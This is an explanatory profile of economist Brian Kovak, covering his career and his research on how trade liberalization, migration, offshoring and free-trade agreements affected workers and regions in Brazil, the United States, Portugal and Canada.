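# Brian Kovak: labor economist at Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College

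## Who is Brian Kovak, and how has his career developed?

Brian K. Kovak is a labor economist and Professor of Economics and Public Policy at the Heinz College, Carnegie Mellon University's school of information systems and public policy in Pittsburgh. He studies what happens to workers and the places they live when trade, migration or new technology changes the demand for their labor. People may change jobs, industries or towns, or leave work altogether, responses that economists call labor-market adjustment. Kovak is best known for research on Brazil's trade liberalization, a steep cut in tariffs in the early 1990s. He has also written about Mexican migrants in the United States, offshoring by American multinationals, and insurance for workers whose new jobs pay less than their old ones.

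Other economists cite Kovak mostly for his work on trade. *Regional Effects of Trade Reform*, a 2013 article he wrote alone, had 339 citations by April 2025, according to the EconPapers page *Details about Brian K. Kovak*. A 2017 article on Brazil with the economist Rafael Dix-Carneiro had 260, and a 2016 article with Brian Cadena on immigrants during the Great Recession had 172. These counts cover one family of economics databases, so they are more useful for comparing his papers with each other than for judging their reach. His research has also received some attention in the press, including in the *Financial Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Atlantic*.

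Most of this research examines wages and jobs by local labor market, an area within which most people both live and work. If a factory that hires half its staff from the next county closes, people in both counties lose their pay, and an economist who treated the counties as separate economies would misread both. Statisticians in the United States therefore group counties according to how many people commute between them.

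Kovak compares local areas because national events rarely affect them equally. When a government cuts the tariff on textiles, a town of textile mills suffers more than a farming town, and comparing the two over the following years helps show what the cut did. If workers could move quickly and easily, people would leave the mill town until wages there recovered, and the gap would soon close. In much of his work, Kovak studies how far this happens and how long it takes. Because the method measures how one place fared relative to another, it can't detect an effect that was the same in every town.

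His other recurring subject is displaced workers, people who lose their jobs because their employer closes, shrinks or moves work elsewhere, not because they quit or are fired for their conduct. The distinction matters for research as well as for deciding who deserves help. People fired for poor performance might have earned less in later years anyway. When a whole plant shuts, good and bad workers alike lose their jobs, so economists can more safely attribute a later fall in their earnings to the job loss.

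### Training and posts

Kovak earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at Penn State, a master's at Indiana University, and then a doctorate in economics at the University of Michigan. IZA, an international network of labor economists, dates the doctorate to 2010. The International Growth Centre (IGC), a research center on developing economies, lists the master's as a Master of Public Administration, while CEPR's profile, *Brian Kovak*, lists it as a Master of Public Affairs. CEPR is very likely right, because Indiana calls its MPA a Master of Public Affairs. Either way, it was a professional degree in public policy, and he has worked in a policy school since his doctorate.

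His early papers already touch on technology. The first journal article listed on his RePEc author page, *Brian K. Kovak*, appeared in 2011 and concerns the demand for skills. In 2013 the Federal Reserve Board published his paper with David Byrne and Ryan Michaels on prices in the offshore market for semiconductor manufacturing. That year the *American Economic Review*, one of the most selective journals in the field, published the trade article that established his reputation.

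He began at the Heinz College as an assistant professor and still held that rank in 2014 or later, when he held the college's Dean's Career Development Professorship. He was an associate professor by April 2019, and Research in Color, a mentoring organization in economics, still listed him at that rank in 2022. He was a full professor by the time Carnegie Mellon's Block Center for Technology and Society wrote *Building a Resilient Workforce in the Age of AI and Automation*, its report on an October 2024 conference. According to *Brian Kovak*, a Coursalytics listing that reproduces an older Heinz College profile, he has taught the doctoral course in microeconomics and two doctoral seminars.

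Like most academic economists, Kovak also belongs to research networks, which do not employ their members but circulate their working papers and hold conferences. The most prominent in the United States is the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). He was first a faculty research fellow there, the rank for younger scholars, and kept that title for a time after he became an associate professor. By 2022 he was a research associate, the senior rank. His NBER profile, *Brian K. Kovak*, places him in the International Trade and Investment program, though much of his recent work would fit equally well under labor. The profile also lists a grant for work on wage insurance, a temporary payment to displaced workers whose new job pays less than the old one.

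Kovak has been a research fellow of IZA since he was an assistant professor. IZA developed in Bonn as the Institute of Labor Economics. The Bonn company is now in liquidation, and the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research (LISER) coordinates the network as IZA@LISER. Kovak's newest affiliation is with RFBerlin, the ROCKWOOL Foundation's economics institute in Berlin, where he became a research fellow in August 2026. RFBerlin's profile *Brian Kovak* lists his fields as labor economics, migration, international trade and job displacement.

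His editorial posts have followed a similar path, from development economics through trade to labor. As an assistant professor he became an associate editor of the *Journal of Development Economics*, and still held that post in 2019. He later served as an associate editor at the *Journal of International Economics*, and RFBerlin now lists him as an editor at the *Journal of Labor Economics*. Editors decide which submissions a journal publishes, while associate editors typically advise on them.

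Kovak's first major honor was the 2014 IZA Young Labor Economist Award, given for the best peer-reviewed journal article in labor economics by authors under 40. The winning article was almost certainly *Regional Effects of Trade Reform*, published in 2013, since RePEc lists only one earlier journal article of his, the 2011 paper on skills, in a much less prominent journal. Although *Regional Effects of Trade Reform* measures tariff cuts, it fits a labor prize because it studies how those cuts affect regional wages. It draws on a specific-factors model, a trade model in which labor can move between industries but some capital or land cannot.

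### The people he works with

Since 2015, Kovak has written most of his papers with others, often the same few people. He and Rafael Dix-Carneiro study Brazil and have published on regional wages and employment, on the pay gap between more and less skilled workers, and, in 2023, on globalization and inequality across Latin America. Brian Cadena works with him on migration, especially whether immigrants even out local labor markets by leaving places where jobs are disappearing. Lee Branstetter, a colleague at the Heinz College, worked with him on a study of how Chinese competition affected Portuguese firms and on a paper about why China built too many coal power plants, a topic far from Kovak's usual subjects. Benjamin Hyman and Adam Leive wrote a short paper on wage insurance with him in 2021 and a full study in 2024.

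Kovak's Brazilian papers with Dix-Carneiro use linked employer-employee data, which are administrative records that follow individual workers from firm to firm over time. These records take years to learn and clean, so two economists who have done that work have good reason to use them to study several questions. Their first papers appeared in 2015, and they were still producing work together in 2023.

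### The turn to technology

Kovak's official biographies changed over the same period. When he was an assistant professor, the IGC described his research as being about migration and trade. By 2019 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, in *Brian K. Kovak*, had added technological change. In 2024 the Block Center's program for a conference on automation, *Workforce Resilience in a Changing Technological Landscape*, added policies to support displaced workers. Scholars usually supply these short biographies themselves, so they are fair evidence of how Kovak wanted others to see his work.

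Two grants supported the change. The smaller, of $149,244, came from the Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science. Kovak's fellow investigators were Laurence Ales, Erica Fuchs and Kate Whitefoot, all of Carnegie Mellon, and the team spanned economics, engineering and public policy. The foundation's *Emerging Manufacturing Technologies and the Demand for Skills* describes a sharp fall in US manufacturing employment and the loss of middle-income jobs that came with it. The team wanted to know how much of the fall was due to technologies such as collaborative robots (which work beside people), augmented reality and 3D printing.

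The method differs greatly from that of his trade research, which compares places that a tariff cut hit hard with places that it barely touched. That comparison is not possible for a technology that few factories have yet installed, so the team proposed to use detailed engineering data on how factories make things to model production in motor vehicles and in optoelectronics, the part of the semiconductor industry that makes devices for sending or detecting light. With these models, the researchers could work out how a new machine would alter the steps of production, how those changes would affect the tasks that workers perform, and which skills employers would then want more or less of. They would then connect the models to production functions, the equations economists use to relate inputs such as labor and machinery to output.

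This approach is attractive because its predictions rest on physical facts about a process rather than on extrapolation from earlier machines. But even when studied closely, two sectors are a narrow base for claims about manufacturing as a whole. An engineering model can also show what a factory could do with a technology, but that doesn't settle whether its owners will think it is worth buying.

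The project led to only modest output under Kovak's name. In 2018 he, Ales and Whitefoot, with Hakki Ozdenoren, presented *The Sources of Capital-Labor Substitutability* at the annual meeting of the Society for Economic Dynamics. The paper may well have grown out of the project, since three of the four investigators took part and the title refers to how easily a producer can replace workers with machines, which is close to the question in the grant. RePEc lists no journal version.

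The larger award was an Andrew Carnegie Fellowship in 2019. The Carnegie Corporation, a philanthropic foundation, chose 32 fellows that year from nearly 300 nominations and gave each up to $200,000 for a research sabbatical, as Quicksall and Kizielewicz (2019) reported in *Lorrie Cranor, Brian Kovak Named Andrew Carnegie Fellows*. In his project, "Emerging Technologies and Labor Market Disruptions", Kovak planned to develop new tools to identify the workers whom emerging technologies were most likely to harm and to evaluate a promising way of supporting them. The university's Manufacturing Futures Institute, which works on digital manufacturing, had supplied part of the seed money. Kovak said he would use the money to study what new technology does to the labor market and what governments could do about it.

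Kovak's later work is easier to connect to the second aim. Within two years he was publishing on wage insurance with Hyman and Leive. Wage insurance fits the description of a promising approach to supporting workers, although Quicksall and Kizielewicz did not say which approach he had in mind. The first aim, a tool for finding the workers most exposed to a new technology, is harder to match with his later publications, since none of the titles RePEc lists through 2025 suggests one.

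NEP, a service that announces new economics working papers by field, offers a rough guide to Kovak's research. Of the 26 Kovak papers it has circulated, it filed 16 under international trade, eight under labour economics, six under migration and only one under technology and industrial dynamics, with some papers in more than one field. He has turned to technology in his grants, his talks and the policies he evaluates, but his research is still mostly about trade and migration, and his evidence on displaced workers comes largely from shocks other than automation.

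### His role at the Block Center

Much of Carnegie Mellon's research on automation and work has been done through the Block Center, which studies the social consequences of new technology. According to the center's *The Future of Work Initiative*, its program on jobs tracks how new technologies affect the American labor market, develops policies to spread the benefits more widely, and tries to use the technologies to help people left behind by the changes. Kovak's interests overlap with the labor market and policy work.

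Kovak is an affiliated faculty member of the Block Center, so he takes part in its work but holds his post in the Heinz College. On October 25, 2024, he spoke at a conference on automation and the workforce that the center held with the Heinz College. Economists presented papers to each other in the morning, and the afternoon was open to local policymakers and the public. According to the Block Center, Kovak gave the afternoon keynote. The other speakers included David Deming of Harvard, John Horton of MIT and Lisa Kahn of the University of Rochester.

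Others have run the Block Center, beginning with Ramayya Krishnan, its founding faculty director, who led it for more than five years and was also dean of the Heinz College when Kovak won the Carnegie Fellowship. Carnegie Mellon University announced that Krishnan would step down in July 2025 and that Kirsten Martin, the college's new dean, would lead the center in the interim. By late September 2026, Michael Luca had taken over permanently, and Crow (2026) described his plans in *Tech policy is at a crossroads*. Kovak is also not among the six advisors the center lists, who include Martin and Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist who won a Carnegie Fellowship the same year he did.

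## What did he and Rafael Dix-Carneiro learn from Brazil's opening to trade?

For most of the twentieth century, Brazil kept many foreign goods out so that its own factories could make them. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade*, calculate that in January 1987 the suspension of import licenses effectively banned imports in 38 percent of the product lines in the tariff schedule. In March 1990 the new president, Fernando Collor, unexpectedly abolished the suspensions and replaced them with tariffs that gave each industry about the same protection. The government then cut those tariffs over five years, from an average of 30.5 percent to 12.8 percent, and they stayed near that level afterwards.

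Tariffs on farm and mining products changed little, while those on clothing and rubber fell by more than 30 percentage points, so the shock to each region depended on what it produced.

Comparing these regions is informative only if the government didn't set each tariff cut according to how the industry was doing. If ministers had spared industries that were already in trouble, for instance, the later gaps between regions would partly reflect those older troubles. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak point out that the cuts followed almost mechanically from the old tariffs, with the highest tariffs falling the most (the correlation between the old tariff and its change is -0.90), and that the pattern of high and low tariffs dated from 1957. They also checked whether pay and employment in the industries with the largest cuts were already on a different path in the 1980s. Mostly they were not, but a test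 with 20 industries is weak, and the result changes when agriculture gets a heavy weight. They therefore control for earlier trends throughout.

### From tariff cuts to a regional shock

Economists had already been averaging tariff cuts across a region's industries because it seemed sensible. In *Regional Effects of Trade Reform*, Kovak (2013) derived the right average from a specific-factors model.

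In the model, a region has a fixed number of workers, who can switch between local industries, so every industry pays the same wage. Each industry also uses equipment or land that cannot switch, such as looms or fields. When a tariff cut lowers the price of clothing, the mills need fewer workers at the old wage. Farms will hire them only at a lower wage, because each extra worker on the same land adds less to the harvest. The regional wage falls until everyone has work again.

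The size of the fall depends on how readily each industry sheds or absorbs workers. In the simplest version of the model, the percentage change in an industry's employment is

(price change − wage change) / φ

where φ is the share of the industry's costs that goes to things other than labor. The region's workforce is fixed, so the jobs that some industries lose must equal the jobs that others gain. Solving for the wage gives

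wage change in region r = the sum over industries i of β(r,i) × price change in industry i

β(r,i) = [λ(r,i) / φ(i)] / [the sum over industries j of λ(r,j) / φ(j)]

Here λ(r,i) is the share of the region's workers in traded industries who worked in industry i before liberalization. The weights β add up to one. An industry gets more weight if it employs many local people, and also if labor makes up most of its costs, because such an industry sheds more workers for a given fall in price.

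In their later papers, Kovak and Dix-Carneiro measure the price change as the change in the logarithm of one plus the tariff rate. An import that costs 100 before duty costs 130 with a 30 percent tariff and 110 with a 10 percent tariff, so cutting the tariff from 30 to 10 percent lowers its price by about 15 percent, not 20. Using tariff changes in place of price changes assumes that prices inside Brazil moved with the tariff.

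Suppose a tariff cut lowers clothing prices by 20 percent and leaves farm prices unchanged. Non-labor costs are 25 percent of total costs in clothing and 50 percent in farming. One region has mostly mills and the other mostly farms.

| | Mill region | Farm region |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers in clothing | 60% | 25% |
| Share of workers in farming | 40% | 75% |
| Clothing share divided by φ | 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4 | 0.25 / 0.25 = 1.0 |
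| Farming share divided by φ | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 | 0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5 |
| Weight on clothing (β) | 2.4 / 3.2 = 0.75 | 1.0 / 2.5 = 0.40 |
| Regional shock | 0.75 × 20% = 15% | 0.40 × 20% = 8% |

The model predicts that wages will fall by 15 percent in the mill region and 8 percent in the farm region, a gap of 7 percentage points.

Barbers, builders and shopkeepers do not appear in the table, although they make up much of any workforce. No tariff applies to a haircut, but its price depends on local wages and spending, which both fall when the mills are in trouble. Kovak assumes that prices in nontraded industries fall in line with those of the region's traded goods. Including these industries would then leave the average unchanged, so he drops them. Entering them with a price change of zero would shrink the measured shock. If they had half the weight in the mill region, the shock would appear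 to be 7.5 percent instead of 15. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak later checked the assumption against a measure of local nontraded prices and confirmed it.

When Kovak applied the measure to Brazil, he found that wages fell 4 percentage points more in regions where the price decline was 10 percentage points larger. In the example, that would make the gap between the two regions 2.8 points. Wages moved in the direction the model predicts, but by less than half as much. Some workers may have left the hard-hit regions, contrary to the model's assumption of a fixed workforce, or prices may have fallen by less than the tariffs did.

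### A gap that kept growing

In *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics*, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017) found that the effect on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after 10. Labor economists had usually expected migration to close regional earnings gaps over time.

Their linked employer-employee data come from a register that Brazil's Ministry of Labor compiles every year. Both firms and workers have reason to keep it accurate, because firms face fines if they fail to report and workers need accurate entries to claim several public benefits. The register covers nearly everyone with a formal job, meaning one with a signed work card that entitles the holder to legal protections and benefits. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak used data from 1986 to 2010 and divided the country into 475 local labor markets.

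Brazil's tariff cuts ended in 1995, so the two economists could trace the effects of a single shock over time. For every later year, they estimate how far outcomes had diverged between regions with larger and smaller cuts, always using the same 1990–1995 cuts. A study of Chinese competition can't isolate one shock as clearly, because Chinese exports kept growing and each year's effect mixes old shocks with new ones. Kovak and Dix-Carneiro also compare regions only within the same state, so differences in state policy, such as minimum wages, don't affect the results.

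A region at the 90th percentile of tariff reductions had a cut of 10.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points at the 10th percentile. By 2010, regions with a 10-point larger cut had a 15.9 percent larger fall in formal earnings. The effect tripled in the second decade, so the gap after 10 years must have been around 5 percent. Formal employment followed a similar path. In an early draft, *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics* (2014), Kovak and Dix-Carneiro reported that the effects began to level off in the late 2000s.

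Employers' demand for labor in the mill region must have kept shrinking long after the tariffs stopped changing. Workers' reluctance to move can't explain the widening wage gap on its own. If nobody ever left the region, its wages would stay low, but they would not keep falling behind for another 15 years.

Dix-Carneiro and Kovak attribute the continued decline to the slow loss of capital, meaning machines and buildings. The owner of a mill that has become less profitable keeps using its looms, but as they wear out, invests in a business elsewhere instead of replacing them. Each remaining worker then has less equipment, produces less, and earns less. As local activity shrinks, firms also lose agglomeration economies, the productivity gains from being near other firms and workers, so even the firms that stay become less productive.

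In their 2014 draft, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak mainly emphasized slow-moving capital, with agglomeration as a similar mechanism that would also fit the data. Their supporting evidence included slow changes in the number of firms in a region and in the rate at which jobs disappeared. In the published article, they use both mechanisms and report that together these account for the size and timing of the long-run effect, which is much harder than explaining only its direction.

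Later events could also have widened the gap between regions. The most serious concern was the rise in commodity prices that began in 2004. Farming and mining regions had seen little change in their tariffs, so a boom in soybeans or iron ore would have helped them pull ahead of other regions, which would look like a delayed effect of the tariff cuts. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak built a regional measure of price changes for 19 commodities and controlled for it. They also controlled for the large devaluations of 1999 and 2002, tariff changes after 1995, and privatization. In every case the effects of the tariff cuts stayed large and kept growing. Accounting for cheaper imported inputs, which help firms even as cheaper competing imports hurt them, also made little difference.

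Another possibility is that the most capable workers left the hard-hit regions, which would lower average pay there even if no individual earned less. The register makes it possible to test this by following the same people wherever they go. The regional estimates imply that a worker's yearly formal earnings would be 19.2 percent lower by 2010 after a 10 point larger tariff cut. When Dix-Carneiro and Kovak followed individuals from traded industries, they found a fall of 16.4 percent, so changes in who lived where can explain only a small part of the decline.

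Few people seem to have moved because of the shock. The working-age population of hard-hit regions did not shrink relative to that of other regions, and workers who started out there were no more likely than others to hold a formal job somewhere else later. According to the 2014 draft, people who did move tended to avoid badly hit destinations. It is less clear why so few left, since a pay gap that widened for two decades should have been a strong reason to go.

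### Where the workers went

The register omits informal work, done without a signed work card, which often accounted for more than half of all employment in Brazil in these years. Someone who disappears from the register may be unemployed, retired, or working informally. *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade*, published in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2019, therefore combines the register with Brazil's census, which counts everyone every ten years but does not follow individuals.

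To study individual work histories, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak followed 585,078 people aged 25 to 44 who held formal jobs in traded industries in December 1989. They compared workers of the same sex, age, schooling, occupation and industry whose regions later faced different tariff cuts. Over the next 21 years, workers from a region with a 10-point larger cut spent 9.9 fewer months in formal work, against an average of 125 months for the whole group. They also lost formal earnings equal to 1.8 years of their old pay. Some found formal jobs in nontraded industries, but too few to make up the difference.

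People who worked in nontraded industries in December 1989 also lost out. In a sample of 973,703 of them, the corresponding loss was 5.7 months. Most of it came from the disappearance of jobs in traded industries that they would ordinarily have moved into later. For example, a shop assistant who might have got a better job at a mill would instead stay in the shop or lose formal work. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak see this as an argument against limiting help to industries that compete directly with imports, as the United States does under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), its program of training and extended unemployment benefits for workers displaced by trade.

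Census data also cover people outside formal work. By 2000, a region with a 10 point larger tariff cut had a 3 percentage point larger rise in the share of working-age people without any job, from a typical level of about 40 percent. By 2010 that difference had disappeared, but the share in informal work had risen by 5.3 points more than elsewhere, mostly through self-employment. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak infer that many displaced workers spent years without a job and eventually settled for informal work. They can't confirm from the census that these were the same people, but the pattern also holds when they follow a single birth cohort from one census to the next.

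They conclude that cracking down on informal work after a trade shock could leave more displaced workers without any job, if informal work is what those workers turn to when formal employers won't hire them. Governments often want to eliminate informal work because it comes without protections and escapes regulation.

Earlier studies of Brazil had found hardly any effect of tariffs on informality. Most looked at manufacturing industries one at a time, so they missed people who left a formal job in one industry for an informal job in another. A study that followed individuals from one year to the next found more people losing work but no rise in moves to informal jobs, as one would expect if the move usually took longer than a year.

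The recovery in informal pay is harder to explain. By 2000, informal earnings had fallen 4.3 percent more in regions where tariffs were cut by 10 points more, but by 2010 the gap had largely closed, even though displaced workers had been crowding into informal jobs. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak suggest that poorer households switched to cheaper goods from informal producers, which would have held up demand for informal workers, but they lack the spending data to test this.

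The recovery affects how to read the 2017 result. When Kovak and Dix-Carneiro combined formal and informal workers, the earnings gap between regions was about the same in 2010 as in 2000. The threefold growth is therefore specific to formal jobs, which are generally the better ones. A persistent gap still contradicts the view that migration evens out regional differences, but it is a less dramatic finding than the growing gap for which the research is known.

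Dix-Carneiro and Kovak had applied the same approach to the pay gap between more and less skilled workers in a short 2015 article, *Trade Liberalization and the Skill Premium*. They extended the specific-factors model to include both groups and found that liberalization had a statistically significant but modest effect on the gap from 1991 to 2010. Where Brazilians lived therefore seems to have mattered more for how they fared under liberalization than their schooling did.

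*Globalization and Inequality in Latin America* (2023), their review of research on the wider region, includes a simple comparison of 18 countries before and after they opened to trade. On average, trade rose by more than 10 percent of GDP within a decade, while unemployment rose by about 3 percentage points and later fell back. Kovak and Dix-Carneiro do not treat the comparison as evidence of cause and effect, because many of these governments introduced other reforms at the same time. In the published version, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2025) conclude that the difficulty of moving between industries and regions is crucial to understanding how trade liberalization affects inequality.

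### Relative losses and national gains

These estimates compare regions, so they miss any effect common to all of them and can't show whether liberalization made Brazil richer or poorer. Suppose cheaper imports and better machinery had raised real incomes everywhere by 20 percent, and the mill region lost 16 percent relative to the farm region. Both would still be better off. The measured gap would be the same if the common effect had been a loss, but then both regions would be worse off.

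Kovak and Dix-Carneiro accept this, and in the 2023 review they warn readers against taking regional results as proof that trade does harm. The same caution applies to the 1.8 years of lost pay, which is measured against similar workers in other regions, not against a Brazil that had kept its tariffs.

If owners shift investment from the mill region to the farm region, as Kovak and Dix-Carneiro propose, some of the widening gap comes from gains in the farm region rather than losses in the mill region. Multiplying the regional estimates by the number of workers would therefore give a misleading estimate of the national effect. The main finding still holds because it concerns the difference between regions, but the papers can't be used as a case for tariffs. Estimating the national effect requires a full model of the economy, and the result depends on that model's assumptions.

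### How certain are the estimates?

A separate problem concerns the margins of error. Two clothing towns at opposite ends of Brazil face nearly the same tariff shock and share everything else that happens to the clothing industry, such as a change in fashion or a new kind of machine. Standard methods may treat the towns as independent pieces of evidence, although they are not. In *Margins*, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak allow for shared shocks within 106 groups of neighboring regions. This accounts for shocks shared by nearby towns, but not for those shared by distant towns that make the same things.

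Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales showed how much this can matter in *Shift-Share Designs* (2019). They assigned randomly generated shocks to American industries and tested whether these had affected real local labor markets. A test that should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time did so up to 55 percent of the time. Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel then showed, in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2022), that a regional comparison of this kind is equivalent to a comparison between industries, so it depends on having many industries with unrelated shocks rather than many regions.

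Brazil does poorly by that standard. Its 475 local labor markets all get their shocks from tariff cuts in about 20 traded industries, and agriculture alone employs a large share of the workers. The estimates of 4 percent for wages and 15.9 percent for formal earnings remain the best guesses, but their true margins of error are probably wider than the conventional ones. The steady growth of the effect from year to year is also less reassuring than it seems, because every yearly estimate relies on the same tariff cuts. If those cuts happened to be correlated with some other long-run difference in trends between industries, all the estimates could be biased. The controls for commodity prices and exchange rates address the most likely trends of this sort, but unmeasured ones could still affect the results.

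## What has he found about migration, offshoring and import competition elsewhere?

In Brazil, few people left the regions that were losing jobs. Kovak and other coauthors have studied four more shocks, in the United States, Portugal and Canada. Workers fared very differently across them, and much depended on who lost work and what other jobs were available to them.

### Mexican-born workers in the Great Recession

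The recession that began in late 2007 destroyed far more jobs in some American cities than in others. Cadena and Kovak (2016), in *Immigrants Equilibrate Local Labor Markets*, used those differences to study which workers move when local jobs disappear and whether their moving helps the people who stay. They compared changes in metropolitan areas' payroll employment with changes in where less-educated workers lived. Mexican-born workers shifted away from hard-hit areas much more readily than similarly educated US-born workers.

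A made-up example shows why this could protect the people who stay. Suppose two cities each have 100,000 less-schooled workers, all employed, and each loses 10,000 jobs. If nobody leaves the first city, 10 percent of its workers end up without a job. If 5,000 Mexican-born workers leave the second, 95,000 people compete for 90,000 jobs and only about 5 percent end up without one.

To test whether this had happened, Cadena and Kovak compared US-born workers in areas with many Mexican-born residents and in areas with few. In the areas with many, the link between local job losses and a US-born worker's chance of having a job was roughly 50 percent weaker. They had estimated a reduction closer to 40 percent in their 2013 draft. According to NBER's *Immigrants and Local Labor Markets* (2013), a summary of that draft, the same mobility also reduces local workers' gains from job growth, because immigrants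 move to booming cities and take some of the new jobs.

The evidence on who moved is stronger than the evidence on who benefited. Cities with large Mexican-born populations differ from other cities in their industries and housing markets, and any of these differences might have softened the recession for US-born workers there. The protection also depends on workers who are willing and able to leave, so a city without them may not have it.

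The American recession also hurt communities in Mexico. In *The International Transmission of Local Economic Shocks Through Migrant Networks*, Caballero, Cadena and Kovak (2023) compared Mexican communities by how badly the recession hit the American places where their migrants usually went. In communities with strong ties to the worst-hit places, more migrants came home, fewer people left, and families received less money from abroad. Local employment and hours rose while wages stayed the same, probably in part because families had to replace the lost income. Spending on durable goods and on children's education slowed. Cadena (2026) lists another project with Kovak, María Esther Caballero and Marieke Kleemans, which uses migrant networks to study how Mexican immigration affects American labor markets.

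### Portuguese firms and the rise of China

A Portuguese shoe factory could lose sales to Chinese competitors both in Lisbon and in export markets such as France and Germany. A study of Portugal's imports alone would miss the competition abroad, which matters a great deal to a small country that exports much of its output.

In *The China Shock and Employment in Portuguese Firms*, Branstetter, Kovak and colleagues (2019) measured Chinese competition within Portugal separately from Chinese competition in Portuguese firms' export markets. They matched linked employer-employee data to each firm's trade transactions, so they knew what a firm made and where it sold it. A firm that sold mostly shoes to Germany counted as heavily exposed to competition abroad if Chinese shoe exports to Germany surged, even if few Chinese shoes reached Portugal.

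Chinese exports might also have grown fastest in products where European producers were already failing, in which case the failures would have caused the imports. Branstetter and colleagues therefore predicted Chinese competition in Portugal and Western Europe from changes in China's trade with the United States. Problems specific to Portuguese shoemakers shouldn't affect how many shoes China sells to Americans. But the method fails if a change in tastes or technology hurt the same product in both Europe and the United States.

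From 2000 to 2007, Portuguese firms that faced larger increases in Chinese competition in their export markets cut employment significantly, but they were hardly more likely to close. The pattern was the opposite in the study's earlier years. Portuguese law made it hard to lay off workers or reduce their pay or hours, so for many firms closing was the only feasible way to adjust. Branstetter and colleagues found the later job cuts surprising because dismissal rules were still strict. Under such rules, a firm can still shrink slowly by not replacing people who leave.

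In a summary for VoxEU, a site where economists explain their research, the four coauthors went further and argued that the loss of exports and jobs left Portugal and similar economies more vulnerable to the euro-area debt crisis. This is plausible, but comparing more and less exposed firms can't establish it, since the crisis affected both. Job cuts at a firm also don't show what happened to the workers, who may have found jobs elsewhere.

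Branstetter and Kovak's article on Chinese coal power, written with three other coauthors, appeared in *The Energy Journal* in 2021.

### American multinationals and their foreign staff

When an American company hires abroad, it might replace workers at home, but it might also cut its costs, sell more, and so need more engineers and managers in the United States. Kovak, Oldenski and Sly (2021) tried to find out which effect is larger in *The Labor Market Effects of Offshoring by U.S. Multinational Firms*, using firm-level data held at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

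A company with a popular new product will hire both abroad and at home, and a company in trouble will do neither, even if foreign hiring has no effect on domestic jobs. To measure that effect, the researchers therefore needed something that made foreign operations cheaper without directly changing the demand for a firm's American workers.

Kovak and colleagues used bilateral tax treaties, under which two countries avoid taxing the same profits twice, to study offshoring. When the United States signs one, running an affiliate (a foreign business that the American parent owns) in the other country becomes cheaper. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time among firms that a treaty affects with the change among firms that it doesn't. This removes the effect of anything that changes all multinationals alike, such as a global boom. The comparison would still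 be biased if treaties arrived just when the affected firms were about to grow anyway.

A 10 percent increase in employment at foreign affiliates raised employment at the American parent by 1.3 percent. For a company with 5,000 workers abroad and 10,000 at home, 500 more foreign jobs would mean about 130 more American ones. Kovak and colleagues reported in the 2017 version that the simple correlation between foreign and domestic hiring was much larger, as one would expect if successful firms grow both at home and abroad. The Bureau of Labor Statistics described that version as evidence that offshore activity may have modest positive effects on domestic employment.

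The effects on whole industries and regions were smaller still. Suppose a carmaker starts producing its own wiring in a foreign plant. Its cars become cheaper to build, so it sells more of them and hires workers in Michigan. But its former wiring supplier in Ohio loses the contract and cuts jobs. An industry estimate includes those lost jobs, while the firm-level estimate includes only the jobs added in Michigan. Kovak and colleagues found losses of this kind when vertical multinationals, whose affiliates handle different stages of production from the parent, expanded abroad. Employment fell at other firms in the same industry that had no foreign operations.

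Firms that opened new affiliates also added fewer American jobs than firms that expanded existing ones. The average of 1.3 percent is therefore too optimistic for new foreign plants, which are what opponents of offshoring usually have in mind. The estimates are also net figures, so an increase of 130 jobs at a parent company could consist of 300 new engineering jobs and 170 lost assembly jobs. The workers who lose the assembly jobs may not be able to do the engineering.

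### Canadian workers after free trade

*The Long-Run Labour Market Effects of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement* (Kovak and Morrow, *Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) is the closest to the work on Brazil, because it also starts from a tariff cut and follows workers for many years. The agreement took effect on January 1, 1989, and removed nearly all tariffs on non-agricultural trade between the two countries by 1998. Canada's tariffs on American goods had averaged about 9 percent, and American tariffs on Canadian goods about 3 percent.

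Kovak and Peter Morrow, an economist at the University of Toronto, used tax records showing what a random tenth of Canadian workers earned from each employer from 1984 to 2004. Canadian employers must file a form giving the reason whenever a worker's pay stops, so the two economists could separate permanent layoffs from resignations and temporary breaks.

Kovak and Morrow compared otherwise similar people who had worked in 78 different manufacturing industries before the agreement. Canada and America each cut tariffs by different amounts in different industries, and the paper estimates the effects of both countries' cuts at once. Canada's cuts exposed Canadian workers to more import competition, while America's helped their employers export. Before 1989, pay and employment had not followed a noticeably different path in the industries that later lost the most Canadian protection.

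Kovak and Morrow also divided the workers by how steadily they had worked before the agreement. Steady workers had earned at least the equivalent of 1,600 hours at the minimum wage in every year from 1985 to 1988. The others were more often young or female.

The clearest harm was to less steady workers at firms with 1,000 or more employees. Kovak and Morrow compared an industry at the 75th percentile of Canadian tariff cuts with one at the 25th, a gap of 6.4 points. These workers were 3 percentage points more likely to be permanently laid off in the industry with the larger cut, against an average layoff rate of 17 percent. American tariff cuts lowered their layoff risk by 2 percentage points across the same percentile range, a gap of 2.5 points.

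The concentration of layoffs at large firms is odd because standard trade theory predicts that imports will mainly hurt small, less productive ones. One explanation Kovak and Morrow consider is that small firms often sell specialized goods to niche markets, and mass-produced imports are poor substitutes for those goods.

Most workers who lost months of work at their old firm made them up elsewhere. The table gives Kovak and Morrow's estimates, converted to months of work gained or lost from 1989 to 2004, for workers whose industry had the larger Canadian tariff cut.

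| Where they worked | Less steady workers | Steady workers |
|---|---|---|
| Original firm | −5.6 | −0.3 |
| Other firms in the same industry | −2.2 | −2.3 |
| Other manufacturing industries | +2.6 | +4.3 |
| Construction | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Services | +2.7 | +0.2 |
| Total, including other sectors | −0.9 | +2.6 |

The total for less steady workers is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Steady workers spent slightly more time employed overall, mostly because they moved to other factories.

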